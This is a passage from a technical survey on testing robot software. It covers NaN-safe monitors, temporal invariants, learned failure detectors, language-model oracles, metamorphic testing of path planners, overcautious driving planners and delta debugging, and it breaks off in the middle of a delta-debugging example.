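| (NaN, 0) | Passes | Passes | Violation |
| (2.5, 2.5) | Passes | Passes | Violation |

Test code can also mishandle NaN. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues print part of a monitor for Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot. It reports a violation if the torso-lift joint's position is below 0 or above 0.4, its speed is above 0.1, or its effort is above 450. All of these comparisons are false for NaN, so this fragment would accept a joint position of NaN.

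The monitor also needs a trustworthy source for the speed. If the tool has overwritten the speed field with NaN, a monitor that reads the altered message will report the tool's change as a failure. The monitor should read the original message or take the speed from the simulator.

### Rules about time and several quantities

Complex invariants relate two or more quantities, often over a period of time. One example from Hutchison and colleagues is that when a robot's motors are on, its fans should never be off for more than 10 seconds. As a formula:

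```
for every time t: if the motors were on throughout [t - 10 s, t],
then the fans were on at some moment in [t - 10 s, t]
```

A rule for emergency stops needs to allow time for a moving robot to brake. A monitor that literally applied the rule "the robot must not move while the emergency stop is engaged" would report a failure at almost every press of the button. Zizyte and colleagues more practically require the robot to come to a full stop within two seconds, which a tester can write as a small state machine.

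| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Someone engages the emergency stop | Braking, with the timer at zero |
| Braking | The timer reaches 2 seconds | Must stand still |
| Must stand still | not (speed <= 0.01 m/s) | Failure |
| Braking or Must stand still | Someone releases the emergency stop | Driving |

If someone engages the stop at 12.0 seconds, a speed of 1.2 metres per second at 13.0 seconds is acceptable, but 0.3 metres per second at 14.1 seconds is a failure. The tolerance of 0.01 allows for noise in the speed measurement. If the speed messages stop arriving, this state machine never reaches Failure, however fast the robot is going, so the tester has to combine it with a deadline for those messages.

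Complex invariants can also expose ignored inputs, modes that contradict each other and wrong values that lie within their bounds. Some require geometric checks, such as detecting when a robot arm hits its own body. For this, a tester draws a box around each part and has the simulator report when two boxes overlap. Using such a check, Zizyte and colleagues found that an invalid joystick message made the arm of the Niryo One, an open-source robot, collide with its body. They had reported a similar fault in a proprietary assistance robot. Its developers did not fix the fault, which later occurred in use and ruined the tool at the end of the arm.

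ASTAA's monitor can check such rules during a run or afterwards on the log. Checking afterwards lets a tester apply a new rule to old runs without repeating them.

### How many bugs the stronger checks find

Crash and hang checks caught 100 of the bugs in the ASTAA study, or about 69%. That share is high partly because many of the systems came without a safety specification, which left the testers few invariants to check. In one system that did have a specification, Hutchison and colleagues report that 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang.

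The 2021 study looked only at systems that the group had tested with invariants. The testers altered recorded messages, replayed them, and counted the bugs they would have missed without an invariant checker. System A is a proprietary platform for unmanned ground vehicles, and the other four systems in this table are open source.

| System | Bugs found | Bugs found only with invariants |
|---|---|---|
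| System A | 27 | 22 |
| ArduPilot, software for drones and other vehicles | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch, a warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
| TurtleBot, a rover-type development platform | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One, a robot arm | 1 | 1 |

The share is 81% for System A and 26% (9 of 34) for the four open-source robots together. The paper also covers four smaller proprietary systems, but its text and table give different counts for them.

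The difference between 81% and 26% is probably due more to the testing than to the robots. System A came with a concrete safety specification, and half of its 22 invariant violations involved complex rules. For the open-source robots, the testers took their rules from online documentation. They also counted each complete, diagnosed report to System A's developers as one bug, but for the open-source robots they counted each combination of a scenario and an altered field that led to a failure. One missing check in the code could therefore count several times.

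System A may also be the system behind the 64% in the earlier study, since Zizyte and colleagues say it was the only mature system they tested that came with a concrete specification. The two percentages therefore may not independently confirm each other. The safer conclusion is that a tester who checks only for crashes will miss some dangerous faults, and perhaps most of them where good safety rules exist.

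Designers can plan for a crash, for example by making the brakes engage when the control program stops running. If the program keeps running while the robot drives too fast, this safeguard doesn't engage the brakes.

More rules do not help if the monitor cannot observe what went wrong. Tuzikov tested this by writing fake repairs for 11 bugs that hid the failure without correcting the defect. The benchmark accepted all 11, and all 162 individual checks passed. In one case, setting a number in the localisation program to zero caused a division by zero. The fake repair stored the new value in a variable that no other code used. This stopped the crash, but the operator could no longer change the setting. The robot moved just as before, because the setting only controls how often the program refreshes its set of position estimates.

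Comparing the whole spread of measurements with that from a correctly repaired robot worked somewhat better. It rejected four of the 11 fakes and none of five correct repairs. A looser threshold rejected seven fakes but also one correct repair. The samples are small, and Tuzikov designed the fakes to deceive. Still, if two states of the software produce identical observations, no rule about those observations can tell them apart. In a robustness test, a bad value that corrupts a stored setting also goes undetected unless the setting affects something the monitor records.

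### When nobody has written the rules

Most systems the NREC group tested had no testable safety specification. Testers can rarely take their criteria from a project's own tests either. Tuzikov cites ROBUST, a collection of real bugs in ROS software from 2010 to 2018, in which only 15 of 156 runtime bugs came with a test that exercised them.

The easiest way to make up for missing safety requirements is to infer limits from the documentation. A manual may state a top speed or a joint's range even if nobody called it a safety requirement. The ASTAA records contain 19 bugs that violated inferred rules, 11 of them simple and 8 complex. The developers fixed most of these bugs, which suggests they accepted the inferred rules as real requirements.

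Testers can also infer limits from normal runs. Zizyte and colleagues suggest flagging any gap between messages more than three times as long as the longest normal gap. If the longest gap in ordinary driving is 60 milliseconds, the monitor reports gaps above 180 milliseconds. An estimated limit of this kind led the testers to potential infinite loops in System A.

Inferred limits can be badly wrong. Afzal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which experts wrote three rules for the speed and rotation of an ArduPilot drone, including a maximum speed of 20 metres per second. About 70% of the runs that broke these rules were correct. Testers should ask the developers whether an inferred limit is a requirement before reporting violations of it.

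Rules can be worded using templates, which are sentences with gaps, such as "whenever ___ happens, ___ must follow within ___ seconds", that have a ready translation into a formal language a monitor can evaluate. The emergency-stop rule fits this template. Zizyte and colleagues recommend starting with published collections of such patterns, but warn that templates do not replace an explicit set of safety requirements. The person filling in the gaps still has to know, for example, whether two seconds is soon enough.

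Another approach compares two runs. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input is changed in a known way. If T is the change to the input and S the expected change to the output, the relation is:

f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

The sine of x equals the sine of π − x. If a program's values for sin(1.2) and sin(π − 1.2) differ by more than a small rounding error, the program is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the correct value. For the delivery robot, a tester could move the whole simulated world 100 metres east, including the robot, its goal and every obstacle. The robot's path should also move 100 metres east and otherwise stay the same.

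Metamorphic testing needs two runs per query, and the comparison needs some tolerance because a robot never drives exactly the same path twice. A violation shows that at least one run is suspect, but not which one. A robot that speeds in both runs still satisfies the relation. Metamorphic relations are also of little use for exceptional values, since NaN plus 100 is still NaN. They are better at exposing wrong answers to valid inputs, which crash checks and safety invariants mostly miss.

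### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

Several groups have tried to avoid writing rules by recording normal runs and flagging new runs that differ from them. Katz and colleagues recorded low-level measurements, such as the number of machine instructions executed and the range of memory addresses used. An algorithm grouped similar normal runs into clusters, which represent the robot's usual modes of operation. Each new run p then received this score:

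score(p) = the smallest value of d(p, C) / a(C) over all clusters C

Here d(p, C) is the distance from the new run to the centre of cluster C, and a(C) is the average distance of that cluster's own runs from the centre. Suppose a new run lies 3 units from the centre of a tight cluster with an average distance of 2, and 8 units from the centre of a loose cluster with an average distance of 10. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. The method flags runs that score above 1, so this run counts as normal. The threshold is rather strict, because a normal run can exceed it by lying a little farther than average from the centre of its own cluster.

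With the best of three measuring tools, the method detected every failure of a planning program in the group's own research robot and half of the failures of Fetch. Checking only for core dumps detected 44% and 6%. The experiment could not show whether the method finds dangerous behaviour that invariants miss, because the researchers used hand-written invariants to decide which runs had failed and would have counted any such discovery as a false alarm. The measurements also contain no data values, so a robot can break its speed limit without changing them.

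Katz, Timperley and Le Goues later trained a classifier on runs already labelled correct or wrong, in *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022). Binary instrumentation inserts measuring code into a program while it runs, so it does not require source code. The researchers' tool made a simple Linux command take 186 times as long, but robot software tolerates the slowdown better because its components spend much of their time waiting for one another.

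The researchers planted artificial faults in ArduPilot and recorded 1,778 runs, 120 of which they judged wrong from the drone's simulated position. Using 26 measurements from the end of each run, the classifier found 90% of the failures, and 99% of its alarms were correct. That precision was measured on data in which the researchers had duplicated failed runs until they matched the number of correct runs. At the same error rates, the original mix would give about 108 correct alarms and 15 false ones, a precision of 88%. For most of the run, the classifier's accuracy on the balanced data was between 50% and 58%, barely better than guessing, so it could not have been relied on to stop a drone before the failure was visible.

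Mithra uses telemetry that a vehicle already logs, such as position and speed. It sorts the logs by command and groups similar flights, allowing for differences in duration. For the command to wait at a location, for example, it found two normal patterns, both of which the manual describes. The drone either flies to the location first or stays where it is. Mithra flags a new flight if the nearest group contains fewer than five flights, or if the flight's distance from that group's centre exceeds the group's average by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

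Afzal and colleagues trained Mithra on 2,500 random missions without labelling which were correct, then tested it on 233 correct and 233 wrong missions involving 24 ArduPilot bugs. It detected 56.0% of the wrong missions and also flagged about 19% of the correct ones. It detected every wrong mission for four of the bugs but only about one in seven for another. It did better on F1/10, a self-driving model racing car.

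| Detector | System | Failures detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, clustering | Research robot, planning program only | 100% | 0% |
| Katz and colleagues, clustering | Fetch | 50% | 25% |
| Katz and colleagues, binary instrumentation | ArduPilot | 90% | 1% |
| Afzal and colleagues, Mithra | ArduPilot | 56.0% | 25.3% |
| Afzal and colleagues, Mithra | F1/10 | 74.9% | 15.4% |

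The rows cannot be used to rank the methods because they describe different faults and different mixtures of correct and failing runs. The last column in particular depends on how common failures are. If 50 of 1,000 test runs were failures and Mithra had the same error rates as in the ArduPilot experiment, Mithra would flag 28 of the failures and about 180 of the 950 correct runs. A person would have to examine more than 200 runs to find those 28 failures.

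All of these alarms indicate that a run differs from the training runs or, for the trained classifier, resembles the runs labelled wrong, but the behaviour may still be correct. Afzal and colleagues assume that a mature system behaves correctly most of the time, so rare behaviour is probably faulty. However, some correct behaviour, such as an emergency stop, is also rare. Robustness testing makes the problem worse because its inputs are deliberately unusual. A robot that receives NaN, rejects it and brakes may run code that it never ran in training, so a detector may flag the run even though the robot handled the error properly.

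The opposite mistake is more dangerous. ArduPilot broke its speed limit in normal operation, so a detector that learned from those runs would treat speeding as normal. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, a 2025 review of work on ordinary software, states that an oracle must capture the intended design, not just what the code already does. The review covers small units of code, but the same difficulty applies to a whole robot. Learned detectors are therefore most useful for choosing which runs a person should look at first, while an invariant the developers have agreed to can be a failure criterion by itself.

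### Rules and verdicts from language models

Language models can use documentation and plain-language instructions, which contain information about intended behaviour that telemetry lacks. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, describes tools that give a model a program's documentation and ask it for an assertion or invariant. Other tools have the model turn metamorphic relations into executable checks. *Tratto* (2025) builds general rules such as "result > 0" piece by piece. Because such a rule applies to every input, it is practical for the large test suites that automatic generators produce. This work concerns ordinary software, where a function returns a result that an assertion can check directly.

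*MANGO* (2026) applies the idea to robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Several language-model agents read the instruction and write checks that a simulator can run, one for each elementary part of the task. The agents need neither source code nor a formal specification. The checks mainly test whether the robot completed the task, which is the question robustness testing leaves out. An instruction to put a can in a basket doesn't specify how fast the arm may move near a person, so a tester would still have to supply safety limits separately.

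A model can also act as the oracle itself. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, asking whether the arm had completed its task. It had done so in half of the videos. Each verdict cost about three cents and took about seven seconds. When the task was to put an object into a container, GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than 2% of the failures but rejected about 26% of the successes. When the task was to move one object near another, Gemini accepted about 57% of the failures.

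Many of the wrongly accepted runs had come close to success. In one, the arm put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of the Pepsi can specified in the instruction. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Saurabh and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated probabilities could be used to identify verdicts that needed rechecking. Gemini assigned an average probability of at least 99.99% to its verdicts on every task, including the one where it accepted most of the failures.

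## Testing robotic planners

A planner computes a path, motion or sequence of actions from a start, a goal and a model of the world. Many planners take one structured request and return one plan, with no feedback loop. A tester can run such a planner without the rest of the robot and send it thousands of requests, either newly written or taken from an altered log.

Suppose the delivery robot has a planner that divides the floor into square cells and looks for a chain of free cells from the start to the goal. A normal request might contain:

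```
start         = (0.75, 0.75) m
heading       = 0 rad
goal          = (4.25, 2.25) m
map width     = 10 cells
map height    = 6 cells
cell size     = 0.5 m
obstacle list = 60 entries, one per cell (1 = occupied, 0 = free)
```

The planner answers either "success" with a list of points, or "no path found".

Such queries are quick. In *Search-Based Test Generation for Robotic Motion Planning Algorithms*, a student project at the University of Washington, Baughan, Hatch and colleagues (2021) sent 500 random requests to a small grid planner in about 170 seconds, or a third of a second each. At that speed, the 42,750 two-field tests would take about four hours, compared with five months on a whole robot.

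Some planners replan while the vehicle moves. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a two-part set-up around the open-source driving planner FrenetiX. A route planner computes a reference path through the road network, and a second planner continuously computes trajectories that follow it. A tester can send the route planner single requests, but needs a simulator for the second planner because its output moves the car, which changes its next input.

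*PlannerForge* (2026) treats a complete simulated drive as one query. Each query takes the scenario and the planner's settings as input and returns the trajectory, a collision flag and a log of costs. The tool has the same interface for FrenetiX and for MP-RBFN, which is based on a learned model. This is convenient, but each query requires simulating a whole drive.

Other planners keep data between requests. If the grid planner stores a map and doesn't clear it, it may plan around obstacles that are no longer there. To check for this, a tester can send a request to a freshly started planner, then repeat the request after a hundred others. A planner that doesn't use random numbers should give the same answer both times, unless its designers meant it to remember something.

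In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) found a fault in version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and it can remove the wall only in stop-sign mode. If a lane change fails, Apollo computes a new route and clears its planning history. If the front of the car has already crossed the stop line, Apollo then enters lane-following mode instead of stop-sign mode, so the wall stays and the car never moves again. A tester who sent single requests would not find this fault, because it depends on the order of events.

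### Queries for the grid planner

The tester changes one part of the normal request at a time and decides in advance which responses are acceptable.

| Change to the normal request | Acceptable response | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success with a valid path | "No path found" |
| Goal x-coordinate is NaN | Error that names the goal | Search of the whole map, then "no path found" |
| Start lies in an occupied cell | Error or "no path found" | Path that begins inside the obstacle |
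| Goal lies 2 metres outside the map | Error or "no path found", without delay | Search that never ends |
| Goal equals start | Success with a path of one point | Success with an empty path |
| Cell size is zero | Error before any division | Crash, or infinite coordinates in the path |
| Obstacle list has only 50 entries | Error about the mismatch | Planner reads memory beyond the end of the list |
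| Heading is 10¹⁷ radians | Error within the time limit | Hang |

A NaN goal can make the planner fail without any obvious symptom. The planner stops searching when the distance to the goal is below a tolerance. With a NaN goal, the distance is also NaN and the comparison is always false, so the planner may examine every free cell and then report that there is no path. An operator who sees this report will look for a blocked corridor. Crash and hang checks don't detect the problem, so the tester has to specify that the planner must return an error for an invalid request.

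Contradictory sizes also occur in real robot software. Hutchison and colleagues mention messages in which the stated size of a two-dimensional array disagreed with its width and height. The planner can detect this by multiplying width by height and comparing the result with the number of entries. But if someone swaps the width and height, the product stays the same, so the request passes the check and the planner has the wrong map.

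Simple input checks would have prevented most of the ASTAA bugs, in planners and elsewhere. Hutchison and colleagues judged that checks on single values, such as rejecting NaN, would have prevented 58 bugs, and that checks for consistency between values would have prevented 40. Neither kind of check would have prevented the remaining 14.

The heading of 10¹⁷ radians would cause the angle-wrapping hang described earlier if the grid planner used this loop:

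```
while heading > pi:
    heading = heading - 2*pi
```

At 10¹⁷, subtracting 2π rounds back to the same number, so the loop never ends. At 10¹⁶, the stored numbers are close enough together for the subtraction to work, but the loop needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ passes. At a billion passes a second, that takes 18 days, which is too long for a robot. Infinity also causes an endless loop, since infinity minus 2π is still infinity. NaN does not, because "NaN > pi" is false, so the loop ends at once and the NaN passes to the next function.

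A library function that computes the remainder directly would end the hang. However, a stored heading of 10¹⁷ has lost all information about direction, because the next number that can be stored is 16 radians away, which is more than two full turns. The planner would return a path for an arbitrary heading, so rejecting the request is better.

### What makes a returned plan wrong

A tester can check a returned plan without knowing the best one. For the grid planner, the checks might be:

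```
always:
  the answer arrives within 0.5 s

if the answer is "success":
  the list of points is not empty and contains only finite numbers
  the first point is the start, within 0.05 m
  the last point is the goal, within 0.05 m
  every point lies in a cell that touches the previous point's cell
  the robot's outline hits no obstacle at or between the points
```

The last check has to cover the movement between points. Suppose the path goes diagonally from cell (2, 2) to cell (3, 3), while cells (2, 3) and (3, 2) are occupied. Both points on the path are free, but the robot would have to squeeze through the corner where the two obstacles meet.

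If the planner also assigns times to the points, the tester can check the speed. Two points 0.5 metres apart with times 0.1 seconds apart require a speed of 5 metres per second. The tester can also check curvature, which is the change of direction per metre travelled. A turn of 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, spread over 0.5 metres has a curvature of 1.57 radians per metre and a turning radius of 0.64 metres. A vehicle with a minimum turning radius of one metre can't follow that plan, even if every point is free of obstacles.

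Such bugs occur in ordinary use as well as in tests. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) lists eight bugs that affected motion planning. Four produced paths through obstacles, and the other four produced paths that exceeded the robot's movement limits or left the map.

The tester should check for collisions against the map the planner received. If the laser scanner missed a chair, a path through the chair is correct given that map, and the fault lies in perception. *MoDitector* (2025) applies this principle to driving software by testing whether the planned trajectory collides with the objects the earlier components detected, rather than the objects actually in the simulation.

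### Missing paths, long paths and random answers

When a planner reports "no path found", the result is hard to judge because it may be correct. On a small map, the tester can check it with an exhaustive search. A simple program marks the start cell, then repeatedly marks every free cell next to a marked one until there are none left to mark. If the goal is marked, a path exists and the planner is wrong. Dijkstra's algorithm, which works similarly, finds the length of the shortest path.

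A tester can try every possible map if the grid is small. In a 4 × 4 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, the other 14 cells can each be free or occupied, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 maps. At a third of a second each, testing them all takes about an hour and a half. The 10 × 6 map in the example has 2⁵⁸ variants, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁷, which is too many to test. An arm with six joints has about 2 × 10¹⁵ positions on a single map if each joint moves in steps of one degree. Tests on small maps also miss faults that appear only with large numbers or heavy memory use.

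The exhaustive program has to apply the same rules as the planner. A robot 0.45 metres wide fits through a gap of 0.5 metres, but if the gap straddles two cells, both cells are partly occupied and the grid shows no opening. The planner then treats the gap as blocked, which is correct for the grid even though the robot would fit. Whether that counts as a bug depends on what the planner's designers intended.

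Testers can also send the same request to two planners. If one reports no path and the other returns a path that passes all the checks, the first is wrong for that request. If both report no path, they may both be right, or they may share a faulty collision library. A reference planner can be a slow, simple program that would be useless on a moving robot, so Baughan and colleagues go too far when they remark that there would be little reason to test another planner if one known to be bug-free were available as a reference.

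Testers can use metamorphic relations to detect needlessly long paths without a second planner for comparison. One such relation is that adding an obstacle cannot shorten the optimal path. Suppose a grid planner returns a path of 4.71 metres, then returns a valid path of 4.41 metres after the tester marks one more cell as occupied. The second path was also free on the original map, so the first wasn't the shortest.

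*Metamorphic Testing* (2020) describes a relation that splits the path a planner returns. The tester picks a point on that path and asks the planner for the shortest path from the start to the point, then from the point to the goal. If the two lengths add up to less than the original length, the original path was not the shortest. Another relation swaps the start and the goal, which should leave the length unchanged.

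Each relation has conditions that are easy to overlook:

- An added obstacle can legitimately shorten the path if the planner minimises something other than length. A planner that prefers open space may take a wide detour, and an obstacle in that space can make the short, narrow route preferable. The tester has to compare costs instead of lengths.
- Splitting the path fails if the robot's heading matters, because the robot may arrive at the middle point facing the wrong way for the second part.
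- Swapping start and goal fails with one-way aisles, and with slopes if the cost depends on energy.

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes a relation that first required a simulated drone to make the same number of avoidance manoeuvres in both directions of a route. The researchers later weakened it because the avoidance algorithm can correctly choose a different path on the way back. None of these relations detects a planner whose paths are always 20% too long.

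Randomness also makes planners harder to test. Many motion planners for arms try random positions and connect those that are free, so the same request can produce a different path each time, or none before the time runs out. Every returned path must still pass the checks for collisions, limits and end points, but a single failure to find a path is weak evidence of a fault.

The tester can repeat a request that is known to have a solution and count the failures. Suppose the planner should find a path within the time limit in at least 95% of attempts. A planner that just meets this standard would still fail two or more times in 20 attempts about 26% of the time, so two failures don't justify a bug report. Six or more failures would justify one, because such a planner would fail that often in only about one in 3,000 series of 20 attempts. Tests of path length also need repetition. If identical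 requests return paths between 4.4 and 5.1 metres long, a single shorter path after an obstacle is added may be ordinary variation.

### Experiments on path planners

The ASTAA group tested its autonomous helicopter's motion planning software both as a separate module and as part of the complete system. It tested the unmanned naval vessel's planner only within the complete system. Hutchison and colleagues could not disclose results for individual systems, and they do not say how many of the bugs they found were in planners.

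The student experiment is far smaller but is described in detail. Baughan and colleagues planted five faults, one at a time, in a planner that used A*, a common search algorithm that decides where to search next using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The simulated robot was a 4 by 2 centimetre rectangle in an area 30 centimetres square, with two rectangular obstacles.

| Planted fault | Check that detected it |
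|---|---|
| Goal region too small for any grid point to fall inside | The planner finds no path on an empty map |
| Path extracted to the wrong end point | The planner reports success without a valid path |
| Unsuitable formula for the remaining distance | Estimates along the path contradict one another |
| Distances multiplied by 2³⁰ | The processor detects an integer overflow |
| No check for positions already explored | The planner gives no answer within 15 seconds |

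The researchers compared up to 500 random requests with a guided search, which repeatedly changed the obstacles, start and goal to make the planner examine more positions. Both methods identified all five faulty planners and passed the correct one. Random requests exposed four of the faults in under ten seconds on average. Two doctoral students took between 14 and 143 seconds to find those four, and one student missed the overflow.

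On the correct planner, guided search took 271 seconds and random testing took 170. Guided search made the requests harder mainly by moving the start and goal farther apart and pushing obstacles out of the way, which produced rather dull tests. Baughan and colleagues suspect that guidance would help more on larger problems.

The perfect scores depend on the checks. The researchers found that checking only for crashes detected too few faults, and they designed each check to catch one fault they had planted themselves, whereas a real planner contains faults that nobody has anticipated.

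Metamorphic relations depend less on guessing the fault. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing graph searching based path planning algorithms by metamorphic testing*, defined six categories of relations, applied them to 21 implementations of three algorithms used in a released business product, and reported that the method detected dormant faults. Wu, Xi and colleagues, in *Application of metamorphic testing on UAV path planning software*, also proved that their three relations hold for the drone planner they tested. Without such a proof, a violation may mean that the relation is wrong rather than the software.

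Recent work concentrates on planners that direct many robots at once, such as those in a warehouse. Tests of these planners must check for collisions between robots, because two paths that are each valid alone can still put both robots in the same cell at the same moment or make them swap cells head-on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in *MET-MAPF* that robots should avoid unnecessarily long paths as well as collisions. Their ten metamorphic relations exposed problems that a check for completed missions missed, and different relations exposed different types of problem.

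In *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi-Agent Path Finding Algorithms*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the planners PIBT, HCA, PIBT+ and LaCAM*. Their tool changes the map and the robots' positions together and verifies that the new problem has a solution, so "no path found" is always a wrong answer. With 100 robots on maps of 128 × 128 cells, it found more than 400 cases per planner in which the solution was over 25% worse than it could have been. It also found 37 solvable problems that LaCAM* could not solve even with 30 seconds of parallel computation.

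Failing to find a solution is more serious than finding a long path. PIBT and HCA sacrifice path quality for speed by design, so a long path is a reason to examine that trade-off and not necessarily a bug. Without a solution, the robots don't move, although a longer time limit might have produced one.

### Learned planners

A learned planner gets its behaviour from data or practice and usually has no guarantee of finding a path, or a short one. The checks on a returned plan stay the same, because a collision is a fault whichever planner produced it. Path lengths and missing paths are better treated as measurements rather than as errors. For example, *QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates varied maps and compares multi-robot planners, including learned ones, by success rate and running time.

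Testers can also apply metamorphic relations to learned planners, as *Testing DNN-Based Path Planning Algorithms by Metamorphic Testing* (Lv and Yin, 2020) proposed. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang et al., 2025) tested four learned planners for household robots, which work from camera images. One simulated robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers added an intermediate goal. The planners violated metamorphic relations in 18.7% to 67.2% of tests, depending on the planner and the task. The robots had completed their tasks in these cases, so the violations show that the planners were inefficient rather than dangerous.

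Guided test generation has had mixed results here. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer for learned policies, which are programs that choose the next action from the current situation. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the original MDPFuzz evaluation after fixing three bugs in the code. A simpler baseline found more faults than MDPFuzz in every experiment except the one with the driving simulator CARLA. Together, this result and the student experiment are a good reason to run plain random requests first and keep the result for comparison.

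### Unsafe and overcautious driving planners

Driving planners can fail in three ways: the software can crash, the planner can produce a dangerous plan, or it can fail to proceed when the road is clear. Kim and colleagues looked for the last two in Apollo. They read the source code and found 80 changes of driving mode that the planner allows, such as from lane following to a stop sign, of which 30 were practical to test. They combined these with 32 types of behaviour by one other vehicle, such as cutting in while braking, and used a fuzzer to vary that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

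The 20,635 simulated drives produced 520 failures, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes. A run failed if the car hit something, stood still too long or did not complete its mission. Adding up their counts by type of failure gives this picture:

| Type of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Collision | 22 |
| Collision or standing still (the counts do not separate them) | 91 |
| Standing still | 156 |
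| Standing still or unfinished mission (not separated) | 88 |
| Car did not carry out an emergency stop | 54 |
| Other unfinished missions, mostly failures to pull over | 109 |

At most 113 of the 520 failures, or 22%, were collisions. A tester who checked only for collisions would have missed the rest, including the 54 runs in which the car kept moving after an order to stop. A crashed planning program would probably appear in this table as a car standing still. In 186 runs, the software logged that it could not make a plan or prepare a reference line, so a monitor that read those error messages would have caught those failures with little effort.

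One reason the vehicle stood still was that the lanes in the simulation were 8 centimetres too far apart for Apollo to change lanes. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the lanes' centres is no more than the lanes' average width plus 0.3 metres. The lanes were 3.5 metres wide, so the limit was 3.8 metres, but their centres were 3.88 metres apart. The planner could not reach the destination lane and did not notify the driver.

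In one of the collisions, the perception software first detected a stopped vehicle reliably at about 20 metres. Kim and colleagues put the braking distance at around 6.5 metres, so there was enough room to stop, but the planner prioritised a comfortable ride over full braking and hit the vehicle. The late detection also contributed.

The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and the corresponding failures disappeared, which supports their diagnosis of those four. The tests covered 83.63% of the planner's functions and 63.22% of the outcomes of its decisions. They included only one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction, so they provide little evidence about dense or oncoming traffic.

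Excessive caution is harder to define than a collision, because stopping is often right. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) solves this with rules, called planning invariants, that restrict where the tester may put objects. The tool, PlanFuzz, adds objects such as cardboard boxes beside the road, in places where they should not affect the planner's decision under normal driving rules. The planner fails the test if the car then stops for good or gives up a necessary lane change.

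One example is the code in Apollo that decides whether a lane is blocked. It moves each edge of the lane inwards to stay 0.4 metres from any obstacle on that side, then compares the remaining width with the car's width of 2.11 metres. If the lane is 2.8 metres wide and a box stands just outside each edge, the code subtracts 0.4 metres twice, which leaves 2.0 metres, and classifies the lane as blocked. The car would fit with about 34 centimetres to spare on each side.

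A fuzzer gets little guidance from a planner that outputs only "drive" or "stop". PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the planner came to changing its decision, which requires access to the source code. For example, if two boxes in a 3.5-metre lane leave a gap of 2.7 metres, and that is 0.59 metres more than the planner needs to drive through, a fuzzer could try to reduce this 0.59-metre margin.

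Wan and colleagues tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware with 11,912 starting situations and found nine faults. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one caused an emergency stop. They checked the findings by hand and found no false alarms. When they removed parts of the tool's design, the tool took more than 3.5 times as long on average to find the faults, or failed to find them.

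The same idea works for the grid planner. The tester takes a request with a known path and marks a cell away from that path as occupied. If the planner now returns "no path found", it is wrong, because the old path is still free. The new obstacle must be farther from the path than the planner's intended safety margin, or that result may be correct.

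## Finding which inputs cause a failure

After a failed query, the developer knows that something went wrong but seldom why. Suppose the delivery robot has ten channels, each carrying twenty messages a second. A one-minute run produces 12,000 messages, or 240,000 values if each message has 20 fields. The failure may depend on two messages and three of their fields. The developer needs a short description, such as "the planner crashes if it has a map and then receives a goal containing NaN".

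ASTAA searches in two stages for the inputs that cause a failure. It first removes messages from the log of the failed run until only those needed to reproduce the failure remain. It then works out which fields of those messages matter and what values they must have. Both stages run the software repeatedly with slightly different inputs, so they only work if the failure recurs whenever its cause is present.

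### Why testers replay the log

Rerunning a test case often doesn't reproduce the failure, because noise and timing change the messages its rules apply to. Replaying the log gives the component the same messages it received in the failed run, including the altered ones. Hutchison and colleagues found that even when a feedback loop makes replay impossible, the log is useful to developers as a record of one specific failure.

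In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often collisions recur when simulations of the driving software Apollo are repeated. They took 658 simulated drives that had ended in a collision and repeated each one nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine rounds. In one scenario, the car stopped safely behind a waiting vehicle in 16 of 20 simulations but cut off and hit the vehicle in the other four.

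Apollo's planner always returns the same plan for the same input. Its plans varied because it had received different messages by the time it began to plan. An ordinary log doesn't show which messages had arrived, because it records when a component published a message, not when the planner received it.

DeFT, the researchers' tool, reconstructs the missing information about which messages the planner used. The planner starts when a certain message arrives, such as a new prediction of how other vehicles will move, and it uses the latest message it has of each type. DeFT guesses a starting time between that message's arrival and the plan's publication. It then selects messages published before that time, preferring recent ones. For each type, it rules out messages older than the one it selected for the previous plan. Finally, it runs the planner on the selected messages and compares the new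 plan with the recorded one.

DeFT reproduced 224,888 of about 231,000 plans exactly, whereas repeating the whole simulation reproduced about 1,100 on average. It also reproduced a faulty plan for each of the 658 collisions every time. DeFT reproduces only the plan that would lead to the collision, so a developer looking for a fault in the steering or braking software would need another method.

### Delta debugging on eight messages

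The first stage uses delta debugging, which repeatedly leaves out part of the input and checks whether the failure still occurs. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, applied it to a web browser that crashed after 95 user actions and found that three of the actions were enough to crash it.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner crashed during a replay of these eight messages:

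```
1  battery level         5  robot position
2  map                   6  laser scan
3  robot position        7  goal with x = NaN
4  laser scan            8  battery level
```

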